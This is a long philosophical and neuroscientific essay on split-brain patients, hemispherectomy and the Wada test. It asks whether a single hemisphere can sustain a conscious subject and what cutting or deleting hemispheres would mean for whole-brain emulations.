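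A faithful emulation of somebody born without a corpus callosum would include the substitute routes that link their hemispheres. The builders would need to copy all of these routes, but they wouldn't need to know which ones mattered. A scan that missed very thin tracts, or software that filled gaps from a standard map of the brain, could remove the fibres that connected the person's hemispheres. A model that included only the cortex could also lose the connection, if it turned out to run through the thalamus or midbrain.

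Such an emulation would also be easy to divide. An anterior commissure with 3.5 million fibres would need about 0.08 gigabits per simulated second, by the same rough method that gave 5.6 gigabits for a whole callosum. Engineers who judged a link's importance by its traffic might think this one could safely fail, even though it might be the only direct link between the two halves of the cortex.

The emulation could also help solve Sperry's paradox, at least for one person. From one saved state, engineers could cut the anterior commissure, the midbrain crossing and the shared signals from the thalamus, separately and then together, and repeat the naming and matching tests each time. If one cut brought on a disconnection syndrome, they would have found the route that had prevented it. If the emulation could still name objects in either hand after all three were cut, each half must have had its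 own touch and speech, and its success on those tests would not have been evidence of a single subject.

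## Is the right hemisphere of a split brain conscious?

When a patient with a complete callosotomy says "I saw nothing", the statement usually comes from the left hemisphere and describes only what that hemisphere saw. Researchers have to infer what the right hemisphere experienced, mainly from what the left hand does.

The dispute involves three claims:

- The right hemisphere has experiences, so there is something it is like to see the spoon even if the patient can't say so.
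- The right hemisphere is a subject distinct from the left.
- The right hemisphere is self-conscious, meaning that it can think of itself as itself, with its own face, name, moods and plans.

A cat probably has experiences without being self-conscious, and the same could be true of a split-brain patient's right hemisphere. The right hemisphere's experiences might also belong to the same subject as the left hemisphere's.

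### What the left hand can do

A fairly simple mechanism might match a picture of a spoon to the feel of one, but other trials are harder to explain that way. *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren 2025) describes one that Sperry reported in 1974. The word "key" appeared on the patient's left and "ring" on her right, and she said she had seen "ring". When the experimenter asked her to find the object with her left hand, she passed over a ring and a keyring and took a key. She then said she had picked up a ring.

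The neurophysiologist John Eccles gave more examples in *Brain, Speech and Consciousness*, a lecture to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. After a dollar sign appeared on the left, the left hand chose a quarter from a set of objects that included no banknotes. After a picture of a wall clock, it chose a toy wristwatch. The patients seem to have been matching meanings, since a quarter looks nothing like a dollar sign.

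The right hemisphere also understands a good deal of language in some patients. Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, reports vocabulary tests in which one patient's right hemisphere understood single spoken words as well as a typical 11-year-old, and another's as well as a typical 16-year-old. Both scores were only two years below those of the left hemisphere. The right hemisphere did much worse with whole printed sentences.

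Some of the best evidence that the right hemisphere is conscious comes from unprompted behaviour. Sperry describes patients who gave a wrong answer aloud and then shook their heads in disgust, apparently because the right hemisphere had heard the answer and knew it was wrong. Eccles describes patients who could copy a drawing of a cube with the left hand but not with the right. While the right hand struggled, the left kept trying to correct the drawing, and the experimenter had to hold it back.

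### Recognising oneself

By the mid-1970s, some critics were prepared to grant the right hemisphere an elementary kind of consciousness but not self-consciousness. Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel (1979), in *Self recognition and social awareness in the deconnected minor hemisphere*, tested this with two patients:

1. The patient wore a contact lens carrying a tiny screen that moved with the eye and blocked half the visual field. He could look at pictures for as long as he liked while only one hemisphere saw them.
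2. The researchers showed him four to nine pictures at a time. They mixed strangers with the patient himself, his relatives, pets and belongings, and famous people.
3. He pointed to the picture he recognised, liked or disliked, or gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The right hemisphere's choices showed roughly as much knowledge of the patient and his social world as the left's. Sperry's 1977 paper reports that one of the patients, L.B., using his right hemisphere, gave a thumbs-up to Churchill and a ballet scene, a thumbs-down to Hitler and a war scene, and a level thumb to Nixon. He gave a photograph of himself a thumbs-down with a wide, sheepish grin.

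When pictures were shown only to the right hemisphere, patients' emotional reactions reached the left hemisphere even though the pictures didn't. Patients made remarks such as "something nice" without knowing what they were reacting to. After several guesses, they might ask "Was it me?" and be satisfied with that answer.

Picking out a familiar face is weak evidence of self-consciousness, since L.B. could pick out his pets too. The patients could also find their own portrait among similar photographs when the experimenter asked them, which is stronger evidence. The left hemisphere couldn't see the photographs, so the right must have connected the request with the patient's own face. The grin is harder to interpret, and Sperry adds "we think" when he calls it self-conscious. Only two patients had the lens, and Sperry calls them his "two best" cases, so other patients' right hemispheres might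 do much worse.

### Patient P.S.

The most detailed answers from a right hemisphere came from a boy known as P.S., whose surgeons cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976. His right hemisphere couldn't produce speech, but it could spell. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) questioned it by asking a question aloud but saying "blank" in place of the key word, which then appeared to the left of the dot for 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. P.S. spelled his answer with two alphabets of Scrabble letters, mostly using his left hand. In each of these trials, he couldn't say what word had appeared.

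| Question, with the flashed words in italics | Spelled answer |
|---|---|
| Who *are you*? | Paul |
| Would you spell the name of your favourite *girl*? | Liz |
| … your favourite *person*? | Henry Wi Fozi (the actor Henry Winkler, who played Fonzie on television) |
| … your favourite *hobby*? | car |
| What is *tomorrow*? | Sunday |
| In one word, how would you describe your *mood*? | good |
| If you had your choice, what *job* would you pick? | automobile race |

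When the researchers later asked his left hemisphere the question about mood, he answered "silly". When they asked aloud what he would like to do for a living, he said he guessed he'd be a draftsman.

LeDoux and colleagues also had each hemisphere rate the same 16 words from good to bad by pointing to a number. The right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative. About a month later they used a different list and scale, and the two hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of the 16 words. P.S. was difficult to manage on the day of the first test and calm on the day of the second. The researchers designed these tests to meet Donald MacKay's demand for evidence that each half assigns its own values and sets its own priorities.

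The answers that the split-brain patient P.S. spelled out are good evidence that his right hemisphere was self-conscious. It could give his name, report a mood and choose a job, and it could use the whole alphabet to answer. But the left hemisphere might have helped, because it heard most of each question, could easily have guessed "Paul" for "Who blank?", and controls the right hand, which sometimes joined in the spelling.

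The evidence that the two hemispheres wanted different things is weaker. People are more likely to describe a daydream when a question begins "If you had your choice" than when it is about earning a living, and many teenagers with undivided brains would answer the two questions differently. In the second set of ratings, the right hemisphere rated "drafting" one step more favourably than the left did. The disagreement in the first set is better evidence of separate values, but it comes from a single test.

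### The left hemisphere's explanations

P.S. also took part in the most famous trial in the split-brain literature, which Gazzaniga and LeDoux published in the late 1970s. A picture of a chicken claw appeared on his right and a snow scene on his left. He then chose related pictures from a row that both hemispheres could see, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

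The left hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it had apparently made up a reason for what the left hand did. Gazzaniga called the process behind such explanations the interpreter, and came to see it as central to our ordinary sense of being one person who acts for reasons.

This trial isn't evidence against experience in the right hemisphere, because a shovel was a sensible choice for snow. But it is a reason to trust the patients' spoken reports less. A patient who says that he feels like one person, or that he did something for a particular reason, might be explaining his behaviour after the fact. Patients don't always offer such explanations, though. Sperry's patients sometimes watched their left hand succeed at a task and said "Now, why did I do that?"

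Gazzaniga also stressed that only a handful of the several dozen patients studied had right hemispheres with much language. LeDoux and colleagues wrote that in every other patient, where the right hemisphere lacked sophisticated language, evidence of consciousness was lacking too. They suggested that a rich language system might be necessary for the richer parts of mental life, and warned that P.S. shows what *can* exist rather than what normally does. His seizures began in the left temporal region at about age two, which may be why his right hemisphere had so much language.

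Their warning about P.S. is right, but the link between language and consciousness could be a result of how the patients were tested. A hemisphere that doesn't understand a question can't spell an answer to it, whatever it experiences. Sperry also thought the right hemisphere of a typical right-hander had substantial, if limited, language. The disagreement was partly about which patients were unusual, and there were too few patients to settle it.

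### Could it all be unconscious?

Eccles went further than Gazzaniga. He held that the conscious self is in contact only with the left hemisphere, through its language areas. His main reason was that the speaking patient knows nothing of what the right hemisphere does. But we'd expect this ignorance even if the right hemisphere had experiences, as long as it couldn't pass them on. Eccles also pointed out that one of the speech areas is usually larger on the left, even in a five-month-old fetus. This is evidence that the left hemisphere develops specially for language, but it bears on consciousness only if consciousness depends on language.

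Blindsight provides a better reason to doubt that the right hemisphere is conscious. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of the visual field, usually because of damage to the visual cortex, yet they can guess where something is or which way it is moving much better than chance. Perhaps the right hemisphere guides the left hand in the same unconscious way.

Lövgren replies that people with blindsight don't use what they detect as someone conscious of it would. He cites a thirsty patient who could say where an object was in her blind area but didn't reach for it, although it was a glass of water. The woman who found the key, by contrast, had to understand a word, work out what a key would feel like and search for one.

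I think this reply is fairly strong, but complexity alone isn't decisive, because people can process some of a word's meaning without noticing the word. The search for the key also resembled a blindsight test in that the experimenter had told her to do it. The unprompted behaviour is therefore more important. When the left hand tries to correct the right hand's drawing, it acts without being told to, which the thirsty patient didn't do.

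A person with blindsight has an intact corpus callosum, so if any part of her brain consciously experienced the glass, she could probably report it. But in a split-brain patient, the hemisphere that denies seeing anything didn't receive the picture.

Zaidel (2021), in *Independent and unified consciousness co-existence in commissurotomy cases*, argues that the right hemisphere couldn't have shown its specialised abilities without conscious awareness. But the brain does many specialised things unconsciously, so a list of the right hemisphere's abilities can't settle whether those particular abilities need consciousness.

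### People who can't speak, and animals

Sperry argued that we already attribute consciousness to beings that can't tell us about it. Some people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can't speak at all, but we don't conclude that they have stopped having experiences. Those who recover can sometimes describe what that period was like. Drugs can also leave a person temporarily unable to speak, as in some Wada tests. We infer that animals are conscious from their behaviour and from how much their brains resemble ours, and a human right hemisphere resembles a whole human brain much more than a cat's brain does.

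Eccles made the same comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He said the right hemisphere had something like the status of an animal's brain, and that we have to be agnostic about the conscious life of animals, even our own dogs. So he was partly agnostic about whether the right hemisphere is conscious, rather than simply denying it. For anyone confident that dogs are conscious, his comparison is a reason to think the right hemisphere is too.

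The argument from aphasia has a gap, because a person who recovers speech and remembers being unable to speak had a connected brain throughout, whereas the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient rarely gets a chance to report. J.W., who began to name pictures shown on his left more than a decade after surgery, may be the closest case to such a recovery. If his right hemisphere had gained some control of speech, it might have been able to say whether it had been aware during the earlier tests.

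Together, these arguments make it likely that the right hemisphere of a typical split-brain patient has experiences. The evidence that it is self-conscious is good for L.B., N.G. (the other patient with the contact lens) and P.S., but weak for the others.

### Is it a distinct subject?

Self-recognition is little help with this question. P.S.'s hemispheres might both answer "Paul" because they belonged to one subject, or because they belonged to two subjects who had grown up with the same name, body and memories.

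Evidence of separate, conflicting processing is more relevant. In an experiment by Trevarthen that Sperry describes, split-brain monkeys looked at two panels through polarising filters, so that each hemisphere saw something different in the same place. The panel that earned food showed a circle to one hemisphere and a cross to the other. The monkeys usually worked with one hand. When the experimenters made them use the other hand and the other hemisphere's vision, they found that this hemisphere had been learning the opposite rule.

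This shows that two streams of learning can run at once, but both might belong to a single subject with a divided consciousness. Lövgren concludes only that *if* the experiences of "key" and "ring" belonged to one subject, they weren't phenomenally unified. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter goes further. According to Washington University in St. Louis' summary of her book *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, she argues that a split-brain patient has two minds, each a subject of experience, but is still one of us, and that self-consciousness is the key to reconciling these claims.

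### The silent part of an emulation

Suppose an operator cut the midline links in an emulation that communicated only through its voice. Judging by split-brain patients, the left half would keep talking and might sincerely say that nothing was missing. Its report would be no evidence that the right half had stopped having experiences. If the cut were somewhere other than the midline, the silent part might not understand questions, in which case the operator couldn't test it as LeDoux's team tested P.S.

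An operator could give a silent right half its own way to answer, such as a simulated hand and a set of letters. Using software to translate the half's activity directly into sentences would be riskier, because software that had learned what people usually say might produce fluent answers with little basis in that activity, much like P.S.'s explanation of the shovel.

Engineers could also read the silent half's internal states and might find a pattern that appears whenever that half sees a spoon. To check that the half uses this information, they could change the pattern to the one for a key and see whether the simulated hand picks up a key. This would be strong evidence of access within that half. But the same test would probably succeed on whatever guides a blindsight patient's guesses, so concluding that the half experiences seeing the spoon would also take a theory of consciousness.

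An emulation might also allow the test that Sperry's argument from aphasia relies on. The operator could restore the links and ask the emulation whether it remembered seeing the spoon. If it described the spoon and what the silence had been like, its report would resemble a recovered aphasia patient's. But it might be constructing the memory from information that the silent half had stored without experiencing anything, and the same doubt applies to the patient's report.

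## Can one hemisphere alone sustain a conscious subject?

It is hard to tell what the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient experiences, because the left hemisphere produces most of the speech and may contribute to the patient's other answers. People who have only one hemisphere don't pose this problem because, as Blackmon (2016) points out in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, no other connected hemisphere could be producing their behaviour. Some of them finish college, hold regular jobs and write online about their experiences. Blackmon concludes that they are conscious by any standard doctors use, and it's hard to disagree.

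### What surgeons take out

After an anatomical hemispherectomy, a patient keeps more than nine-tenths of the brain's neurons, so the phrase "half a brain" overstates the loss. Surgeons remove all the cortex on one side and varying amounts of the tissue beneath it, according to *Diagnosis and Surgical Treatment of Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*. They leave the brainstem, the cerebellum and the whole of the other hemisphere, including its thalamus and basal ganglia (clusters of cells deep in each hemisphere that help control movement).

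The depth of the operation varies a lot. Some surgeons spare the thalamus on the operated side, and others remove part of it. Karnosh and Gardner report that a post-mortem on one patient from the early operations showed that the surgeons had removed most of the basal ganglia on that side and a good part of the thalamus.

Surgeons now generally prefer a hemispherotomy, which disconnects the hemisphere but leaves it in the skull. Whether that hemisphere has experiences is a separate question. Patients who had a hemisphere completely removed are clearer evidence on whether one hemisphere is enough, because the other can't be contributing.

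### People who lost a hemisphere as children

Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, studied six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. The table gives their scores on two parts of an IQ test, on which the population average is 100.

| Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Age when studied | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
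|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 months | 21 | 91 | 72 |
| Right | 4 years | 20 | 109 | 95 |
| Left | 6 years | 22 | 101 | 95 |
| Right | 7 years | 29 | 105 | 74 |
| Left | 8 years | 22 | 109 | 89 |
| Right | 11 years | 31 | 118 | 86 |

All six did better on the verbal part, even the two who had lost the left hemisphere. This fits the crowding effect, in which visual and spatial skills may suffer when language moves into the right hemisphere. *Growing up without a right hemisphere* (2026), a case report on a boy tested at 6 and 10, notes that researchers know much less about how those skills develop after surgery on the right. Kliemann's team chose people who were doing well, so the scores show what is possible with one hemisphere but are a poor guide to the typical patient.

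The team also scanned the six patients at rest. They divided the remaining hemisphere into 200 patches, sorted these into seven standard networks, and compared the results with single hemispheres from six matched volunteers and 1,482 other people. Activity in patches of the same network was about as closely correlated as in the volunteers. Activity in patches of different networks was much more closely correlated than usual, and four patients averaged above the 95th percentile of the large sample.

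Kliemann and colleagues suggest that the extra links between networks might be an adaptation that supports thinking and conscious experience. But in their preliminary comparison, the patients with the greatest cognitive difficulties tended to have more of these links. Six patients are too few to tell whether the links help or are a sign of trouble.

Normal-looking networks are also weak evidence of consciousness, because they can persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, and instead used electrical recordings from ten awake children in whom surgeons had disconnected all or a large part of one hemisphere. They measured how steeply signal strength falls from slow rhythms to fast ones, a fall that is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.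 On the side still connected to the body, the patients' values matched those of other awake children. The patients' ability to describe how they feel, which the team also mention, is still better evidence.

Larger groups give a better idea of how ordinary patients do. The Cleveland Clinic followed 115 people who had the operation as children. According to the student newspaper The Tiger, 96 of them (83%) could walk without aid, 80 (70%) had sufficient language skills and 65 (57%) were free of seizures. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a study of 71 children, aged 7.2 on average at surgery, whose cognitive performance changed little afterwards. That paper is mainly about people born with only one hemisphere, most of whom also go on learning across many areas.

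In 2022 Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested whether one hemisphere can recognise both words and faces, since the left normally does more of the work for words and the right for faces. They tested 40 patients who had been about five and a half on average at surgery. IFLScience's *People missing half their brain still recognize words and faces* describes the task:

1. A face or a four-letter word appeared for three-quarters of a second.
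2. A second face or word appeared for 0.15 seconds.
3. The patient decided whether the two were the same.

Average accuracy was above 80% for both words and faces, whichever hemisphere remained, though the comparison group did better. In an interview for Pitt Med's *Overheard*, the researchers presented this as 80% performance from 50% of a brain, which is misleading because guessing alone would get about half the answers right. Someone who knew the answer on 60% of trials and guessed on the rest would score about 80%. More importantly, the side of the surgery made no difference.

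Language recovers well, but not perfectly, after early surgery on the left hemisphere. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, summarise a French study of six children who had this surgery between the ages of 4 and 8. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal within 3 to 8.3 years, but they still had trouble judging grammar and repeating words. *The Psychologist* reports on a boy, EB, who lost his left hemisphere at two and a half. At 17 his everyday speech seemed almost normal, and only systematic testing revealed his difficulties with grammar and naming pictures.

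### How much was the lost hemisphere doing?

In most of these patients, a stroke before or around birth, an inflammatory disease or a malformation had already badly damaged the hemisphere that surgeons removed. Surgeons generally offer the operation only to people who have already lost useful movement in the opposite hand, as *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* explains. The operation also tends to end or reduce seizures that were disrupting the healthy hemisphere.

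When a child's scores barely change after surgery, the lost hemisphere may have been contributing little because its functions may have moved to the other side years earlier. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* warns that a diseased hemisphere can hide this reorganisation, so a patient seems to recover quickly even though much of the recovery happened before the operation. These scores therefore underestimate what a person would lose if a healthy hemisphere were removed.

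This doesn't weaken the evidence that the patients are conscious, since they live with one hemisphere now, whenever it took over the other's work. But it does limit the conclusion to hemispheres that had years to adapt, often in childhood. The remaining hemisphere may not be entirely normal either. *Morphometrics of the preserved post-surgical hemisphere in pediatric drug-resistant epilepsy* compared scans of 32 patients with those of healthy people. Preserved right hemispheres differed on every main measure of the cortex, while preserved left hemispheres hardly differed.

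### Adults who lost a hemisphere

Adults who lose a hemisphere are the best test of whether childhood plasticity explains how one hemisphere can sustain consciousness. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, hemispherectomy is just as safe and effective in people over 18 as in young children. But that claim is about survival and seizures, and most adult patients had damage from early life. All nine adults who had the operation at the University of Minnesota over a 49-year period already had a nearly useless hand and no sight in half the visual field. The informative cases are adults who were healthy until shortly before they lost the hemisphere, and they are very rare.

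*Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Danish man who was healthy until 39, when a stroke destroyed nearly all of his right hemisphere. His brain swelled so badly that he fell into a coma, and surgeons removed part of his skull to relieve the pressure. Three years later he was working part-time as a graphic designer.

At 45 he was fully alert and spoke fluently. He could walk, but his left side was weak and he couldn't see the left half of his visual field. He scored 26 out of 30 on a general test of cognition, losing points mostly on visual and spatial questions, and 17 out of 18 on a test of planning and self-control. He had more trouble recognising objects in fragmentary pictures, scoring 8 out of 20 against a normal average of 13. Networks in his remaining hemisphere were also more correlated with each other than networks in the hemispheres of 20 healthy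 people, much as they were in the patients in Kliemann's study.

The Danish case has two weaknesses. The stroke spared a few patches of cortex on the right, and six years is long enough for even an adult brain to reorganise a lot. *Preserved Cognition After Right Hemispherectomy* (Bowren, Tranel and Boes, 2021) addresses the first by describing a previously healthy adult, CB, who had lost the whole right hemisphere. CB's attention was normal on several tests, and unlike many people after a large stroke on the right, she didn't ignore things on her left.

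Both of these adults kept the hemisphere that controls speech. *Speech and other functions after left (dominant) hemispherectomy* (1966), by the neuropsychologist Aaron Smith, describes a patient who lost it. Time's *Neurosurgery* refers to him by the pseudonym Ernest Coe. Surgeons in Omaha removed his left hemisphere in December 1965, when he was about 47, because of a malignant tumour. He was the third right-handed adult known to have had this operation, and the first two hadn't lived long enough to recover full speech.

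His first words after the anaesthetic wore off were curses. Almost eight months later he spoke slowly, in short phrases, and left many sentences unfinished. But he could tell the time, pick out the answers to simple sums, score 24 out of 25 on a colour test and sing "Home on the Range". At weekends he insisted on helping his wife with the dishes.

Coe's right hemisphere might have begun to compensate before the operation, because his seizures had started roughly a year and a half earlier and surgeons had already removed most of the tumour in a previous operation. His doctors also admitted that his recovery might be a fluke. Still, a year and a half of illness in middle age is very different from growing up with one hemisphere.

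Other patients who lost the left hemisphere after learning to speak did worse. Zaidel's Caltech thesis (1973) describes a girl whose left hemisphere was removed because of a tumour. She understood speech fairly well but had severe trouble speaking and could hardly read, write or do arithmetic. *Verbal and Non-Verbal Cerebral Processing*, another Caltech thesis, describes a young female patient who struggled to speak after the same operation but sang with excellent pitch. A patient who had lost the right hemisphere showed the opposite pattern.

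A 55-year-old man had trouble producing speech after a left hemispherectomy, although he had kept talking when doctors anesthetized that hemisphere in a Wada test. *Aphasia after hemispherectomy in an adult with early onset epilepsy and hemiplegia* suggests that his age may have been a factor.

Plasticity therefore explains much more about which abilities patients recover than about why they are conscious. Hertz-Pannier (2002) mentions six children who lost all language immediately after left-hemisphere surgery at ages 7 to 14 and took a year to recover their understanding of speech. It would be very strange to conclude that they had no experiences until their language returned.

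### What the patients show about subjects

Some people are conscious after losing a whole hemisphere, with only the other hemisphere and the structures beneath it. So one hemisphere with its subcortical support can be enough for a conscious subject. Since some of these patients have only the left hemisphere and others only the right, neither one in particular is necessary. One could object that the patients merely behave as if they were conscious, but the same doubt would apply to everyone else.

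This strengthens the case that the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient has experiences. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that nobody would call a person an automaton for having lost the left hemisphere. He thought it would therefore be arbitrary to deny that the right hemisphere's activity is conscious merely because the left is active beside it. The inference isn't quite conclusive, because the split-brain patient's right hemisphere shares a brainstem with a left hemisphere that might dominate it, whereas Coe's had the brainstem to itself. But anyone who thinks this difference removes consciousness should explain how.

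These cases show that the amount of brain the patients kept is enough to sustain a conscious subject, but the minimum could be just below that or far below it. They don't show that cortex is enough by itself, because all the patients kept a working brainstem. Blackmon goes further and argues that each hemisphere had a mind of its own before the operation, but this argument needs premises about what an intact brain contains, and facts about the survivors don't establish them.

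A person with one hemisphere also doesn't necessarily have half as much experience. Some experiences disappear, such as sight on one side, while others seem barely affected, and nobody has a unit for measuring how rich a person's experience is overall. The patient who scored 118 for verbal comprehension, which is above average, reasons well with words, but his score doesn't measure how vivid his experience is.

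### Cutting an emulation down to one hemisphere

If computational functionalism is right and an emulation of a whole human brain would be conscious, an emulation with only one hemisphere probably would be too. This inference is based on hemispherectomy patients, so it holds only if the emulation keeps the parts of the brain that they kept. Deleting everything to the right of the midline would also remove half the brainstem and half the cerebellum, but these patients keep both halves of each.

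Deleting only the parts of an emulation that a surgeon would remove from a brain might save little memory. If every simulated neuron took up the same amount of memory, removing one hemisphere's cortex would free less than a tenth of the total. The saving would be larger if memory depended mainly on the number of connections, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those have very few.

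An emulation copied from a healthy adult would lose a hemisphere that was fully in use. The right comparison is therefore the Danish man, CB or Coe, rather than a child whose brain functions had been shifting out of a damaged hemisphere for years. Judging by such cases, these are the losses to expect in the emulation of a typical right-handed person.

| Ability | If the left hemisphere goes | If the right hemisphere goes |
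|---|---|---|
| Sight | Nothing to the right of where the eyes are pointing | Nothing to the left of where the eyes are pointing |
| Movement | Weak right arm and leg, with little fine control of the hand | Weak left arm and leg, with little fine control of the hand |
| Language | Very little speech at first, perhaps only curses; some understanding; poor reading and writing | Mostly normal |
| Other skills | Poor arithmetic; singing and colour vision may survive | Trouble with fragmentary pictures and with musical pitch |

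The emulation would be spared some of what the patients went through. Its remaining half wouldn't swell or bleed, and there would be no tumour. But it would have had no warning, whereas Coe's right hemisphere may have had roughly a year and a half to adapt.

An operator could imitate a slow illness by weakening one hemisphere's signals over several simulated years while the other learned to take over. As with recovery from a cut callosum, this would help only if the builders had modelled plasticity. If the emulation ran at a tenth of normal speed, the process would take decades of real time.

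Some losses would be easier to work around in an emulation than in a patient. The operator could shrink the whole visual scene and show it in the half of the visual field that still worked. Loss of speech would be harder to work around. An emulation without its left hemisphere might answer questions with a curse or not at all. The case of Coe and Zaidel's patient suggests that somebody would probably still be there who understood part of the question but couldn't reply, so the operator shouldn't conclude that the deletion had destroyed the subject. The operator should let the emulation answer with its left hand, as with the silent half of a split emulation.

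### Would it be the same person?

Families of hemispherectomy patients don't usually think their relative has become a different person. Coe's wife said he still whistled at pretty girls, and the Danish man went back to work as a designer. If being the same person depends on keeping one's memories, character and attachments, both men clearly survived.

An emulation cut down to one hemisphere would have a similar claim to be the same person, but only on a psychological view like this one. On the view that a person is a living human body, Coe is the same person because his body is the same, and no emulation would be the person whose brain it copied. On the psychological view, a copy with only the right hemisphere is the harder case, since it might be unable to speak, write or do its old job. It could still recognise its family and have the same tastes, as the right hemispheres of Sperry's patients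 did. We'd call a man who lost those abilities in a stroke the same man, severely disabled, and there's no obvious reason to judge the emulation differently.

Copying raises a difficulty that surgery doesn't. From one saved state, an operator could run only the left hemisphere on one machine and only the right on another. Each copy would have as good a claim to be the original as Coe had after his operation. But they would see different things and have different thoughts, so they'd be two people, and two people can't both be identical to one. If the left copy would have been the original had it run alone, it's odd that starting the right copy elsewhere could change that.

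It might be better to ask what each copy has kept than to look for a yes-or-no answer. Practical questions would remain, such as which copy owns the original's savings. Keeping the complete saved state would add a third claimant, because the operator could restart the person with both hemispheres at any time.

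## What does putting one hemisphere to sleep show?

Most people who lose a hemisphere have months or years to adapt. The Wada test leaves no time to adapt, because the injection anesthetizes much of one hemisphere within seconds. The effect wears off within minutes, so doctors can question the same person before, during and after, and then repeat the test on the other side.

Doctors use the Wada test mainly before epilepsy surgery, to find out which hemisphere controls speech and whether the patient could still form memories after the operation. *History of the Wada Test* (Loring and Meador, 2019) traces it to Juhn Wada, a Japanese doctor who in the late 1940s was treating a cook with a gunshot wound to the head and seizures that wouldn't stop. Wada injected the sedative amobarbital into the man's carotid artery. The seizures stopped at once, and for a while the man couldn't speak or move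 one side of his body.

### Minute by minute

Zijlmans, Huibers and colleagues (2012), in *The contribution of posterior circulation to memory function*, describe the routine in Utrecht, where doctors tested 106 patients on both sides. With some details from other hospitals, a test goes roughly like this:

1. A radiologist threads a catheter from the groin to the carotid artery in the neck and injects a dye to see where the blood goes. If blood crosses to the other hemisphere or reaches the artery that supplies the brainstem, the sedative could affect breathing and consciousness, as *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation* explains.
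2. The patient holds both arms up. In many hospitals he also counts aloud. The radiologist injects about 125 mg of amobarbital.
3. The arm on the opposite side sinks, and slow waves appear in the electrical recording over the injected hemisphere. The testers in *A voxel‐based asymmetry study* wait for both signs before they begin.
4. For the next two or three minutes, a neuropsychologist tests language, for example by asking the patient to name objects, repeat sentences and follow commands.
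5. About two and a half minutes after the injection, the patient sees three things and hears two that he will have to remember.
6. Strength and speech return. *Wada Test Using Etomidate*, a report on nine patients who received a different drug, gives an average of 13 seconds to paralysis and a little over four and a half minutes to recovery.
7. Fifteen minutes after the injection, the neuropsychologist tests the patient's memory for the five items. Half right is a pass.
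8. After about half an hour, the doctors inject the other side.

The effect on speech depends on which hemisphere is put to sleep. In a 1960 report from Montreal, quoted by Loring and Meador, Wada and Theodore Rasmussen wrote that patients usually stopped counting near the end of the injection. If the drug had gone to the hemisphere that didn't control speech, they could start again within 5 to 20 seconds and name objects correctly while the arm and leg were still completely paralysed. If it had gone to the speech hemisphere, they couldn't count at all during the paralysis. Their first words were "yes" and "no", and they made mistakes in naming things for another one to three minutes.

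### What the drug reaches

The carotid artery feeds the anterior and middle cerebral arteries, so the sedative reaches most of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes on that side. The posterior cerebral artery usually gets its blood through vessels at the back of the neck. It supplies the primary visual cortex, the back two-thirds of the hippocampus, the back of the thalamus and often the upper brainstem. In most patients these areas receive little or none of the drug.

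In some people, including 33 of the Utrecht patients, the carotid artery on at least one side also feeds the posterior cerebral artery, which supplies the back of the hemisphere. When doctors injected a side with this arrangement, memory scores averaged 71%, compared with 82% for other sides. The back of the hemisphere therefore seems to help patients pass the memory test when the drug doesn't reach it.

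The drug can also disturb brain areas it doesn't reach. Zijlmans and colleagues cite studies that found slow waves in such areas, including the frontal lobe of the other hemisphere, probably because those areas had suddenly lost their usual input. A "sleeping" hemisphere is usually partly awake, and the awake one isn't working entirely normally either.

### Do patients lose consciousness?

Wada saw no loss of consciousness in the 15 patients he described in 1949, although he gave 250 mg on each side, twice the Utrecht dose. A few said they felt slightly drunk. Later researchers found that left-sided injections dulled patients more than right-sided ones. Meador, Loring and colleagues (1997), in *Level of consciousness and memory during the intracarotid sodium amobarbital procedure*, tested 97 patients with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of responsiveness. They altered the scale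 so that losing language wouldn't lower the score, but responsiveness still fell further after a left injection.

*Factors affecting degree of sedation after intracarotid amytal injection* reports that 15% of patients became inattentive or unconscious at a starting dose of 125 mg. This happened to 14% of those injected on the side that controlled speech, 4% of those injected on the other side, and every patient who had speech on both sides. Because these figures combine inattention with unconsciousness, complete unconsciousness must have been rarer.

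The order of the injections explains part of the gap. In a randomised trial, *Hemispheric asymmetries in arousal affect outcome of the intracarotid amobarbital test* (1999), left injections lowered arousal more often than right ones, whichever side the seizures came from. The drop was larger when the left side was injected second, presumably because some of the first dose was still in the blood. Still, the left hemisphere may well contribute more to staying alert. But most patients stay responsive with only the right hemisphere fully awake. Unless people can follow instructions without being conscious, John Eccles was therefore wrong to believe that the conscious self is in contact only with the left hemisphere.

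An awake patient can also look unconscious, for at least three reasons.

Somebody whose speech hemisphere is asleep won't answer questions. But once a brief confusion had passed, Wada and Rasmussen's patients could move the arm and leg on the injected side when asked, which an examiner who only listened for answers would have missed.

A patient may ignore a touch because he isn't attending to that side of his body. Meador, Loring and colleagues studied 18 patients in *Right cerebral specialization for tactile attention as evidenced by intracarotid sodium amytal* and found more of this inattention after right injections than after left ones.

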